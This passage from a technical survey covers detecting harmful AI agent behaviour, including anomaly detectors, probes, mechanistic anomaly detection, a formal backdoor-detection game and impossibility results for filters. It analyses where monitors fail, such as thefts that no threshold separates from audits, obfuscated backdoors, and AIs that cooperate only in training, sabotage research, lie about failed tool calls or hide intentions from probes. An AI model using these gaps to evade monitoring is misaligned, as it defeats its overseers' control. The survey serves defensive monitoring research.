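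Writing out reasoning about every transcript takes a lot of computation, so a developer may want to train a reader model to reason in writing and then switch the reasoning off. The model could then lose everything it learned, as happened when the steps were erased. Removing the steps gradually during training looks safer.

### How many examples the steps save

In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) study how much step labels reduce sample complexity in general. They use a model introduced by Joshi and colleagues in 2025, in which a fixed but unknown rule determines each next token from the text so far. The rule is applied T times, and the last token is the answer. The learner is trained on either the answers alone or all T tokens, and in both cases it must predict the answer for a new text.

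If the training examples show only final answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, depending on the family of one-step rules. Hanneke and colleagues show that nearly any slower rate of growth can also occur. If the examples show every step, the number needed does not grow with T, provided the family has a finite VC dimension. Joshi and colleagues had left open whether it might still grow with log T in this case.

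A learner needs fewer full chains than final answers because each chain of T steps provides T labelled examples of the same one-step rule. In the extreme case, the rule contains a long secret sequence of bits and reveals the next one at each step. An answer after T steps then reveals only one secret bit, while the full chain reveals T. These results concern the number of examples, not the learner's computing time, so they complement the parity results but don't explain them.

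The steps help more, though, when their order is consistent. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers on parities of up to 90 bits out of 100. When the steps always went through the bits in the same order, the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on how many bits were in the parity. When each example used an order picked at random from several, the examples needed grew almost in proportion to the number of bits, though this was still easier than learning without steps.

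The chain of thought may also need many steps. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. To compute parity over all bits, this transformer needs a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the length of the input. A conjunction needs no chain, because one head can look for a condition that fails. In experiments with ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 500 bits, training succeeded when the chain included at least about every third step and failed when the chain was shorter.

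### Labelling steps in transcripts

In the billing agent example, these results favour labelling intermediate facts. For each payment, the labels might record, in order, the amount, the payee, which approval covers it, and whether the names match. Learning each of these is a much smaller problem than learning from 200,000 tokens with only the label "harmful". A reader model could write down the same facts in the same order before giving its judgement, which would also put the facts about each payment in one place.

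The labels that have this effect describe facts that are innocent in themselves, such as "this approval names supplier A". Labelling each sentence as harmful or harmless, as Li and colleagues did for FineHarm, would not help, because every sentence in a joint harm would be labelled "harmless" and the learner would get no information about how the sentences combine.

Such labels may be easy to get for synthetic transcripts, because the developer could save the positions of the mismatched approval and the payment along with the final label. Someone would have to find those positions in real transcripts.

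None of the theorems establishes this for realistic text. They assume correct step labels and rules built from clean bits, but a pretrained reader model can already recognize payments and approvals, which probably makes the task easier than the theory suggests. To label the steps, the developer must also know in advance which facts combine to make the harm. This is easy for the supplier policy because it is written down.

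## Detecting anomalies without examples of the harm

The billing company can label the steps of a payment breach because its policy defines one, but it can't label examples of a harm nobody has thought of. It has five thousand transcripts from ordinary nights, which are enough to train a one-class detector. This kind of detector models ordinary behaviour and flags any text that differs from it by more than a threshold.

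### Distance from ordinary behaviour

A common score for this purpose is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer runs ordinary texts through the monitored model and records a list of activations, x, for each. From these lists the developer computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The distance of a new text is

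D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also reflects which combinations are usual.

Suppose the detector reads two activations at the end of each transcript. One rises with the number of customer records the agent has handled, and the other with the number of checks it has logged. On ordinary nights each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, because the agent logs more checks when it handles more records. The formula becomes D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

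| Night | Records, checks | Straight-line distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy but ordinary | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Theft: many records, few checks | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |
| One-off audit: usual records, many checks | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 4.59 |

If ordinary nights follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of them. It also flags the theft, which is closer to the mean than the busy night in straight-line distance but combines many records with few checks, as ordinary nights hardly ever do. But the harmless audit lies farther out than the theft, so no threshold can flag the theft and pass the audit. The method's main weakness is that distance measures only how rare a text is, and the ordinary transcripts don't show which rare texts are harmful.

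Longer texts make the problem worse if the detector scores every token, because the threshold has to rise with length, as it does for the maximum rule. If each token had two activations distributed like those in the example, keeping the false-positive rate at 1% over 200,000 tokens would require raising the threshold from 3.03 to 5.80, and the detector would miss the theft.

Other one-class detectors use different measurements. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations change from one layer to the next and divides each change by its usual standard deviation, ignoring correlations within a layer. For 4,096 activations, this requires 4,096 variances instead of a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, which would be hard to estimate well from five thousand transcripts. In the example, though,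 a detector that ignored the correlation would have only the straight-line distance and would miss the theft. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses the angle between a prompt's activations and the main direction of variation among safe prompts. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which covers outputs as well as prompts, found that accounting for covariance separated safe from toxic text far better.

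### The cost of not knowing the direction

With thousands of activations, most of the variation is unrelated to any particular harm. If d activations are normally distributed, D² averages d on ordinary texts, with a standard deviation of √(2d). A harm that shifts the activations by θ standard deviations in some direction raises that average by only θ². With 4,096 activations, the detector needs a shift of about 15 standard deviations to catch half the harmful texts at a 1% false-positive rate. A linear probe that has learned the direction from labelled examples needs a shift of 2.3 standard deviations.

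Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, try to reduce the number of dimensions a detector has to consider. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one text. In some of their models, 4,096 activations become about 16,000 features, of which around 100 are active in a typical text. Similar texts tend to activate the same features. One of their detectors groups safe texts into clusters, keeps the features that are active most often, and measures a new text's distance from the nearest cluster centre using only those features. With 200 dimensions instead of 4,096, the shift in the calculation above would fall from 15 to about 7, if the harm affects the features the detector keeps.

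The team also proves a bound on the number of safe examples needed. This bound grows in proportion to the number of features active among similar texts, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

They tested these detectors on inputs to six language models and reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

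| Detector | Lowest AUROC among six models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on safe and unsafe examples | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| Clusters, most frequent features | 0.762 | 0.937 |
| Clusters, learned features | 0.794 | 0.919 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.756 | 0.914 |

The better of the two cluster detectors beat the Mahalanobis distance on every model, but on two models by only 0.003. The gap to the probe is much larger than it looks from the AUROC figures. If safe and unsafe scores were both normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.9 would correspond to a recall of about 30% at a 1% false-positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.99 to about 83%. Chen and colleagues report near-optimal results when they calibrate their detectors on labelled examples making up about 1% of the data, but a developer facing an entirely new harm has no such examples.

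### Whether the usual reasons still apply

Mechanistic anomaly detection, as proposed by the Alignment Research Center, is meant to flag texts that the model handles in an abnormal way, even if they look ordinary, and to ignore unusual texts that it handles normally. The detector therefore needs an explanation of why some regularity normally holds, such as a diamond appearing on a vault's camera.

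In the simplest version, a regularity has several separate causes, each accounting for a known share of the trusted cases. The developer chooses a number ε larger than the share of trusted cases that bad causes could account for. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases is "plausibly good". The detector flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

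Suppose the company's ledger balances every morning. On 95% of trusted nights, it balances because the agent matched every payment to an invoice. On another 4.7%, the agent also corrected a typing error, and on the remaining 0.3%, a refund filled a gap. With ε at 0.5%, matching and corrections form a plausibly good set, since they cover 99.7% of trusted nights. If the agent one night balances the ledger by inventing an entry, that set doesn't explain the result, and the detector flags that night. It also flags the next harmless refund. Lowering ε to 0.2% would prevent this false alarm, but the developer would have to be sure that bad causes were rarer than 0.2%.

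The center considers false alarms of this kind manageable and worries more about good actions with no precedent. If the trusted data contains no attempted robberies and the AI then foils one, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason, and the detector may treat this as tampering. The center replies that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable, and that flagging unfamiliar situations for closer oversight may be enough if the concern is an AI that only pretended to cooperate in training. Its more ambitious reply uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate. After a foiled robbery, they agree because the diamond is still there, as on an ordinary day. A robber who tampers with both has to make them agree by other means, so a detector could check whether the usual common cause explains the agreement.

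This approach requires a definition of "explanation" that works for neural networks and a way to find explanations. The center had neither when it published the proposal in 2022. A pretending AI also might not change its reasons, since the long-term goal that led it to cooperate in training might later lead it to betray its developers. The center hopes that the mechanisms would still differ, with the AI's beliefs driving its answers in training and strategic choices driving them afterwards.

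### Experiments on "quirky" models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tests simpler versions of the idea on models with a known quirk. In the original design, described in its *MAD research update*, the group fine-tuned language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". A detector has to tell the two modes apart without labelled examples of the Bob mode.

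In that design, a detector could succeed just by flagging unfamiliar names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They trained detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names, so every test prompt had an unfamiliar name. On every topic except modular addition, detection with the Mahalanobis distance got worse or stayed the same.

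Its average AUROC was 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, two openly released models. Results varied greatly by topic. These are averages over the detectors:

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The population figures are hard to interpret because the balance of "true" and "false" answers changed drastically between the easy and hard questions. The sentiment questions had no such extreme change, and Llama had learned to answer them differently for the two kinds of name. The detectors still did little better than guessing on them. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging because a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

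To get closer to how the model reached its answer, some of the detectors used attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if researchers altered a particular part of the network. On Mistral, the best of these detectors scored 0.852, against 0.846 for the best detector using activations alone. On Llama, the activation detector did better, scoring 0.762 against 0.737. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported no consistent advantage for its mechanistic methods. So far these experiments offer little evidence that the center's distinction between unusual texts and unusual reasons improves detection, although attribution patching is a much cruder tool than the explanations the center has in mind.

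Access to a batch of unlabelled test data helped more. One method, which gives extra weight to directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data, averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This partly makes up for not knowing the direction of the harm, but a few harmful texts among 100,000 would hardly change the variance of a batch. The models also gave only short answers to simple questions, so these scores can't be used to predict performance on transcripts as long as the billing agent's.

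### A formal detection game

These failures might mean that the detectors were poor or that the task is impossible. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove how well the best possible detector could do in a game about backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on a particular input, called the trigger. The game uses functions that output 0 or 1 instead of a language model.

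1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a source of inputs and an ordinary function f from a family F.
2. Chance selects one input from that source as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same family. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which.

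The defender gets a complete description of the function, the input, and the function's output on that input. The defender also knows ε and can request random inputs paired with the function's outputs, but has no clean copy of f for comparison.

The trigger has to be random because f and f* are otherwise interchangeable. This is true even for a family with a VC dimension of only one, the functions that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could pick an f that answers 1 on the trigger and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would almost always see a function that answers 1 on one random input, along with an input on which that function answers 0. No method could then win more than half the time.

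With a random trigger, the defender's best probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

as the VC dimension of the family grows, where Θ leaves out a constant factor. The defender can therefore win with a probability approaching 1 if and only if ε = o(1/VC(F)), which means that ε must shrink faster than 1/VC(F).

The defender uses a learning method to predict what the function should output on the suspicious input, based on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and the function's outputs on them. This sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an input on which f and f* differ. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output. A smaller ε allows larger samples and so better predictions.

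For half-spaces on 4,000 numbers, the constants in the proof guarantee the defender a 99% chance of winning if the two functions differ on at most about one input in six million. The guarantee depends on the VC dimension of the family containing the monitored function. This would be far larger for language models, so the trigger would have to be far rarer. Rare triggers help the defender because a function that differs from f on so few inputs must be unusual in its family. The game also avoids the base-rate problem by presenting the trigger half the time.

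### When detection takes too much computation

The learning method in that proof can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a family "efficiently defendable" if a defender can win with probability 1 − δ in time polynomial in the input length and 1/δ, as long as ε is below a suitable polynomial limit. If an efficient algorithm can learn the family, the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions, so the family is efficiently defendable.

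A family of functions can be defended against backdoors even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. One example is a family of functions whose answers look random. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the original function f, and the defender wins automatically. No efficient algorithm can learn the family, because seeing some of a function's answers doesn't help predict the rest. The proof assumes that all parties have access to a shared source of random answers, and the researchers only conjecture that an ordinary, efficiently computable family would also work.

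Decision trees are a more natural example of detection being easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. When every input is equally likely, a leaf reached after k checks receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 0.1% of random inputs to leaves 20 or more checks deep. If f reaches its answer on the trigger after a checks and f* after b, the two trees disagree on every input that leads to the same two leaves. These make up at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, and the rules limit disagreement to a fraction ε. With ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, a + b must be at least 40. Since a is almost always below 20, b is almost always above 20.

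The defender only has to run the input through the tree once and raise an alarm if reaching the answer took 20 or more questions. This check is faster than any learning algorithm, and it relies on how the tree produced its answer, much as mechanistic anomaly detection would.

If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits, which can represent any computation of reasonable size. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles circuits so that no efficient method can tell which of two equivalent circuits a scrambled version came from. Under these assumptions, an attacker can hide a change to a single answer even from a defender who has the whole circuit. As with long parities, the circuit contains the information needed to find the change, but finding it takes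 too much computation.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI that cooperates only while it believes it is in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, although a trained network could be hard to understand in a looser sense. The analogy is also imperfect because such an AI's trigger need not be random. However, its developers have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

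### Filters outside the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove limits for filters that read only prompts and outputs. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. If such puzzles exist, some language models accept harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

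The result for outputs covers filters that use more computation than the model. For any language model, there is a second model that runs about as fast, and a standard of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the original's. Neither the second model nor the filter can consult the standard while running. Ball and colleagues have in mind harms that are hard to judge from the text, such as a cost-cutting plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients.

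The theorems show that such models exist, not that ordinary training produces them. The researchers acknowledge that their models' behavior is contrived, but note that attackers have exploited seemingly contrived weaknesses before, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million on the Ethereum network. For ordinary models, the results don't rule out effective filters, especially for harms that are easy to recognize, such as sending card numbers to an outside server. The results also don't cover probes, which read the model's activations. But in Christiano and colleagues' game, the defender had a complete description of the function, so access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee detection.

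### New harms against false alarms

The case for anomaly detection is that developers can't list every harm in advance. To test how monitors handle unlisted harms, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations that deliberately excluded seven kinds of failure. One was lying about a failed software call. In the training data, software calls always succeeded and the conversations containing them were safe, so a guard model could learn to treat any conversation with a software call as safe. An anomaly detector can flag the lie because the error message is new.

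On the seven unseen kinds of failure, a guard model alone had an average recall of 39%. Adding the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how improbable the text was raised this to 45%, a larger gain than switching to a guard model 20 times the size, but the combination still missed most of the failures. The team set thresholds using safe conversations similar to the training data, so the false-positive rate behind these figures doesn't cover harmless conversations unlike that data. The benchmark includes safe conversations translated into Swahili to study such cases separately.

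Feng and colleagues reply that developers can add harmless anomalies to the training data so they are no longer anomalous. That would work for the billing agent's first nights in Portuguese. But someone has to check that each flagged transcript is harmless, and a mistake would teach the detector to accept the harm. New kinds of harmless work will also keep appearing, and long transcripts are more likely to contain it. Suppose a harmless but unfamiliar passage begins once every 100,000 tokens on average. A 600-token answer would contain one about 0.6% of the time, and a 200,000-token transcript about 86% of the time.

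A detector that blocked every transcript with an unfamiliar passage would therefore stop most of the billing agent's work. Feng and colleagues argue that extra false alarms may be worth accepting to catch catastrophic failures. Their argument is more plausible if a flag only triggers a closer look. In a cascade, the anomaly detector could pass only the unfamiliar passages to a reader model, which would then judge a few hundred tokens instead of 200,000. However, the reader model would miss a joint harm if half of it lay in a familiar passage.

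## Training-set size and unfamiliar data: measurements against theory

When a developer can get labelled examples of a harm, a linear probe trained on them easily beats an anomaly detector. The VC formula implies that a linear probe on 4,096 activations would need about 410,000 labelled examples for an error of 1%, up to constants and logarithms. Published probes have worked with far fewer, sometimes a few dozen.

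### Why the worst case may not apply

The VC bound does not depend on the source of the data (Sutherland, 2025, *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*), so it holds even for the least favourable source. For such sources, the bound is fairly tight. Kontorovich and Larsen prove in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* that with d activations and n examples, a half-space that fits every training example can still have an error of order d·ln(n/d)/n. At 4,096 activations and 410,000 examples, that expression is about 4.6%. If real probes need fewer examples, their data must be easier than the worst case.

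Learning to separate harmful from harmless examples is easier when the gap between them is wide. Suppose the developer scales every list of activations to length 1, and some half-space separates the two classes with every example at least a distance γ, called the margin, from the boundary. The perceptron, an old learning method, shows why a wide margin helps. For simplicity, let the cut-off be zero, and let y be +1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one. The perceptron starts with its weights w at zero and goes through the examples one by one. Whenever it misclassifies an example x, it adds y·x to w.

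1. Let u be the direction, of length 1, that separates the classes with margin γ. Each correction increases u·w by at least γ, so after M mistakes u·w is at least γM.
2. Each correction increases the squared length of w by at most 1, because w pointed the wrong way on that example. After M mistakes the length of w is at most √M.
3. Since u·w can't exceed the length of w, γM ≤ √M, and therefore M ≤ 1/γ².

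With a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, regardless of how many examples it is trained on or how many activations each example contains. Its chance of misclassifying the next example, averaged over a sequence of n random examples, is therefore at most 100/n. If a developer stopped training at a random point in a sequence of 10,000 examples, the expected error would be at most 1%, about a fortieth of the VC figure.

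A margin of 0.1 is large in 4,096 dimensions. A list of length 1 typically has a component of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, in a random direction. With a margin of that size, the same calculation would give 409,600 examples, no better than the VC bound. For a margin of 0.1, the component along the direction that separates harmful from harmless texts must account for at least 1% of every list's squared length, about 41 times an average direction's share.

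Pretrained activations may meet this condition because training to predict text rewards a language model for representing whatever affects the rest of a transcript, including whether an agent is stealing data. The probe then only has to find a direction that already exists. That direction may not be strong enough, however, and a single mislabelled example can remove the margin altogether. Some versions of the bound allow a few examples to violate the margin.

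Long outputs can also shrink the margin. If 40 tokens in the 200,000-token billing transcript show the theft, they contribute 5,000 times less to the average activations than if every token showed it. A margin 5,000 times smaller would multiply the number of examples in the margin bound by 25 million, and the VC bound would then be lower.

### A forecast for agents that misbehave on purpose

*Theoretical predictions on the sample efficiency of training policies and activation monitors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies learning theory to an AI that deliberately does bad things, such as sabotaging safety research. It covers cases where the AI must take many bad actions to cause serious damage, which gives its developers some hope of identifying examples. They could use these examples to train the AI itself (the "policy") to stop, or to train a probe that flags such actions.

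The VC formulas give an error of about v/n after n examples with clean labels, and an excess error of about √(v/n) with noisy ones. The post compares these formulas with an experiment on learning a half-space by stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, which is slower than v/n. If the error is 10% at 1,000 examples, the faster rate would reach 1% at 10,000 examples and the slower one at 100,000.

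The post uses the slower rate as its default, citing some support from convex optimization theory. There, the average loss of gradient descent approaches that of the best fixed choice at a rate of 1/√n, even if the source of the examples changes during training. This is only a loose analogy, because the error of a half-space isn't a convex function of its weights. According to the post, learning should be much faster when there is a margin, for the same reason as with the perceptron.

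The post's main reason for optimism is that the AI already knows how to behave well. Training would then only need to bring out an existing ability, which the post says took very few examples in earlier experiments. The post also says that an intention to sabotage is likely to be cleanly represented in the activations, where a probe could find it. Developers could make variations on the bad actions they had caught. They could also combine a retrained policy with a probe. The error rates of the two would multiply if their errors were independent, but the post calls that assumption dubious.

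The post also gives several reasons for doubt. One applies only to training the policy, because a policy that misbehaves less produces fewer bad actions to learn from. If the rate of bad actions after training on m of them is 1/√m, the policy would produce only about 13,000 bad actions in a million. Its final rate would then be about 0.9%, instead of the 0.1% that a million bad examples would give. A developer who trains only a probe, and has the AI retry any action the probe flags, avoids this problem.

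The probe may also be unreliable. Training could discourage the AI from representing its intentions clearly, and if the AI schemes all the time, its activations may look no different during a bad action. Developers may confuse honest mistakes with sabotage when they label examples. Long tasks could make several of these problems worse, because sabotage may be harder to distinguish from useful work, and an AI that reasons at length might work out how to subvert its training.

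### Measured learning curves

If more capable models represent properties more clearly, probes on them should need fewer labels. The VC bound suggests they should need more, because larger models have more activations. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested this by training probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labels. Many public safety datasets were too easy or too small for this test, so Wu and Wei built six of their own from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that determines the label. In one pair, the first text states that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) and the second states that he served in the United States Marine Corps (false).

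Error here is 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect ranking. The results for the all-layer probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, applied to true and false statements in seven Qwen2.5 models, roughly follow two formulas. In them, P is the monitored model's parameter count in billions, n is the number of labels, and F is the floor that the error approaches as n grows.

F = 0.15 · P^(−0.22)

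error = F + (0.5 − F) · 3,400 / (3,400 + n√P)

The formulas give these errors:

| Monitored model | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The formula typically differed from the measurements by 0.03, and by 0.115 at most. With a separate curve for each model, getting halfway from guessing to the floor took 8,200 labels on the smallest model and 240 on the largest. The same two laws, with different constants, also fit models from four other families. These results are good evidence that what the monitored model has already learned matters more than the number of weights in the probe.

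The curves also give some support to both of the LessWrong post's candidate rates, depending on the probe. For large n, the formula's excess over the floor shrinks as 1/n. A simpler probe, which reads one layer at the last token, improved more slowly on the same models, at about n^(−0.61). The comparison is rough because the post concerns the share of wrong answers, while Wu and Wei measured ranking.

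Adding more labels cannot reduce the error below a certain floor. On the largest Qwen2.5 model, the error with a million labels was 0.056. If the scores for the two classes were normally distributed with equal spread, this would give a recall of about 47% at a 1% false-positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a similar plateau for a probe trained to detect help with weapons rather than false statements. The researchers used about 25% of their exchanges and found that training on more did not improve the probe. They suggest that data more representative of real traffic could produce better classifiers.

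### Covering the different kinds of harm

The content of the extra examples can matter more than their number. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 machine-written conversations to recognize high-stakes situations, replies that could injure a person, or replies that followed the user's instructions. Each concept included several kinds of conversation. For instance, failures to follow instructions included refusing without reason and contradicting a document the user had supplied.

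Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's results and read off the number of examples that gave half the total improvement. The table gives the median of this number for the full mixture, and the number for probes trained and tested on one kind of conversation. The last column gives the AUROC for probes trained on one kind and tested on the others.

| Concept | Examples for half the gain, full mixture | Same, one kind only | AUROC on other kinds |
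|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 22 | about 7 | 0.98 |
| Injurious reply | 22 | about 7 | 0.86 |
| Instruction followed | 164 | about 11 | 0.80 |

Each kind of failure is about equally easy to learn by itself. Detecting failures to follow instructions takes more examples because learning to spot one kind helps less with the others. The billing company would face the same problem if its agent could steal card numbers by copying a file, pasting them into a support ticket or hiding them in an image. If a probe trained on copying also recognized the other two methods, a small training set would be enough. Otherwise the company would need examples of all three, and a thousand more copying commands would help little.

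These small numbers exclude the separate labelled conversations, between 290 and 1,908 depending on the concept, that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training each probe. The conversations were also short, at most 1,024 tokens. Wu and Wei's probes probably needed more labels partly because each pair shared nearly all its words, leaving few shortcuts to learn.

Harmful examples are usually scarcer than harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether developers should discard harmless examples to balance the two classes. On tasks involving spam and dishonesty, when there were very few positive examples, probes performed better on average if training also included many negative ones. In the later *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), the unbalanced sets had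 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for dishonesty. A company with 5,000 harmless transcripts and three that show theft should therefore probably keep most of the harmless ones.

Training on examples of a related harm can also help. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models as reader models that answer a yes-or-no question with a single token. Training on synthetic chats about cyberattacks made the models much better at judging whether agent transcripts contained dangerous actions that nobody had requested, and closed much of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on such transcripts. When the researchers added more chats to a fixed set of transcripts, performance was still improving at 14 chats per transcript.

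This training had side effects. A model trained only on cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, although the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. When asked instead whether the user was French, it still flagged cyberattacks. Training the model afterwards to follow ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems and kept most of the benefit.

### When new data differs from the training data

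The VC and margin bounds assume that future texts come from the same source as the training set. When they don't, the standard approach, according to *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), is to bound the error using a distance between the two sources. The simplest such bound uses total variation distance. If the distance covers both texts and labels, a detector's error on the new source is at most its error on the training source plus the distance. But two collections of prompts with no text in common have a distance of 1, so the bound allows any error, and experiments are needed to find out whether a detector works on unfamiliar data.

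Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes failed severely on unfamiliar prompts. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by a wide margin, on the activations at the last token of each prompt. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets. They then trained probes on one harmless dataset and one harmful one, and tested them on three new datasets.

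| Test data | Accuracy across seven models and two training sets | Fall from familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions (Dolly) | 79% to 95% | 4 to 21 points |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0% to 31% | 69 to 99 points |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.4% to 43% | 56 to 99 points |

Wang and colleagues summarize the falls as 15 to 99 points, which leaves out the smaller falls on harmless instructions. Accuracy on a set of harmful requests equals recall, so most probes missed most of those requests. Larger models did not reliably help. On HarmBench, recall was lower on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model than on the 4-billion-parameter one with either training set. The advantage that Wu and Wei found for larger models on familiar data may therefore not extend to new sources.

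The team then investigated what the probes had learned. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar datasets, so the wording alone was nearly enough to separate them. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording, but further tests make it likely. In one, a language model replaced the harmful parts of requests with innocent ones but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests. After a second rewrite, which kept the innocent meaning but changed the phrasing, they flagged at most about 17%. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

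Some of the replacements probably read oddly, which could have affected the scores. The training data also did little to make the probes learn more than surface features, since the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and at most 500 from each were used. When the researchers asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time. Better training data might therefore help a probe use information already present in the monitored model. Wu and Wei's paired texts, which share nearly all their wording, are one way to prevent a probe from relying on style.

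### Probes tested on datasets left out of training

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on a wider range of data. They used 13 collections of prompts, nine of which contained attacks or harmful requests. They left out one collection at a time, trained a probe on the rest, and tested it on the one left out. They also adapted Cunningham and colleagues' added question by inserting an instruction after the user's prompt to begin the reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The system discards the instruction after the probe has run, so it doesn't affect the reply to the user.

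Tillman and Mossing (2025) recommended this method in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* because it makes good use of limited training data. They also found that asking the model for a verdict is a reasonable alternative when computation is not limited, but probes could do substantially better with enough training data.

The table gives averages over the nine harmful datasets in David and Fomin's tests, for probes that read a single token.

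| Monitored model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, with instruction | Recall at 1% false positives, no instruction | Recall, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 18% | 42% |

Even without the instruction, the probes ranked most harmful prompts above most harmless ones. So some of the collapse Wang and colleagues found may have come from a threshold that didn't suit the new data, as well as from training on only two datasets. The two sets of experiments used different probes, so they can't separate these explanations.

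With the instruction, recall on individual datasets ranged from 0.5% on one collection of prompt-injection attacks, which try to slip new orders to the model, to 94% on a collection of plainly harmful requests. A developer would also have to choose the threshold without access to the new data, which could make either error rate worse. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which AUROC was 8 to 16 percentage points lower on left-out datasets than on familiar ones, and they don't claim to have eliminated that gap.

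On Llama and Gemma, naming the classes "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as naming them "malicious" and "benign". The meaningful names mattered at strict thresholds, an effect that AUROC alone would not have shown. On Llama, they raised average recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 20 points, whereas "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.

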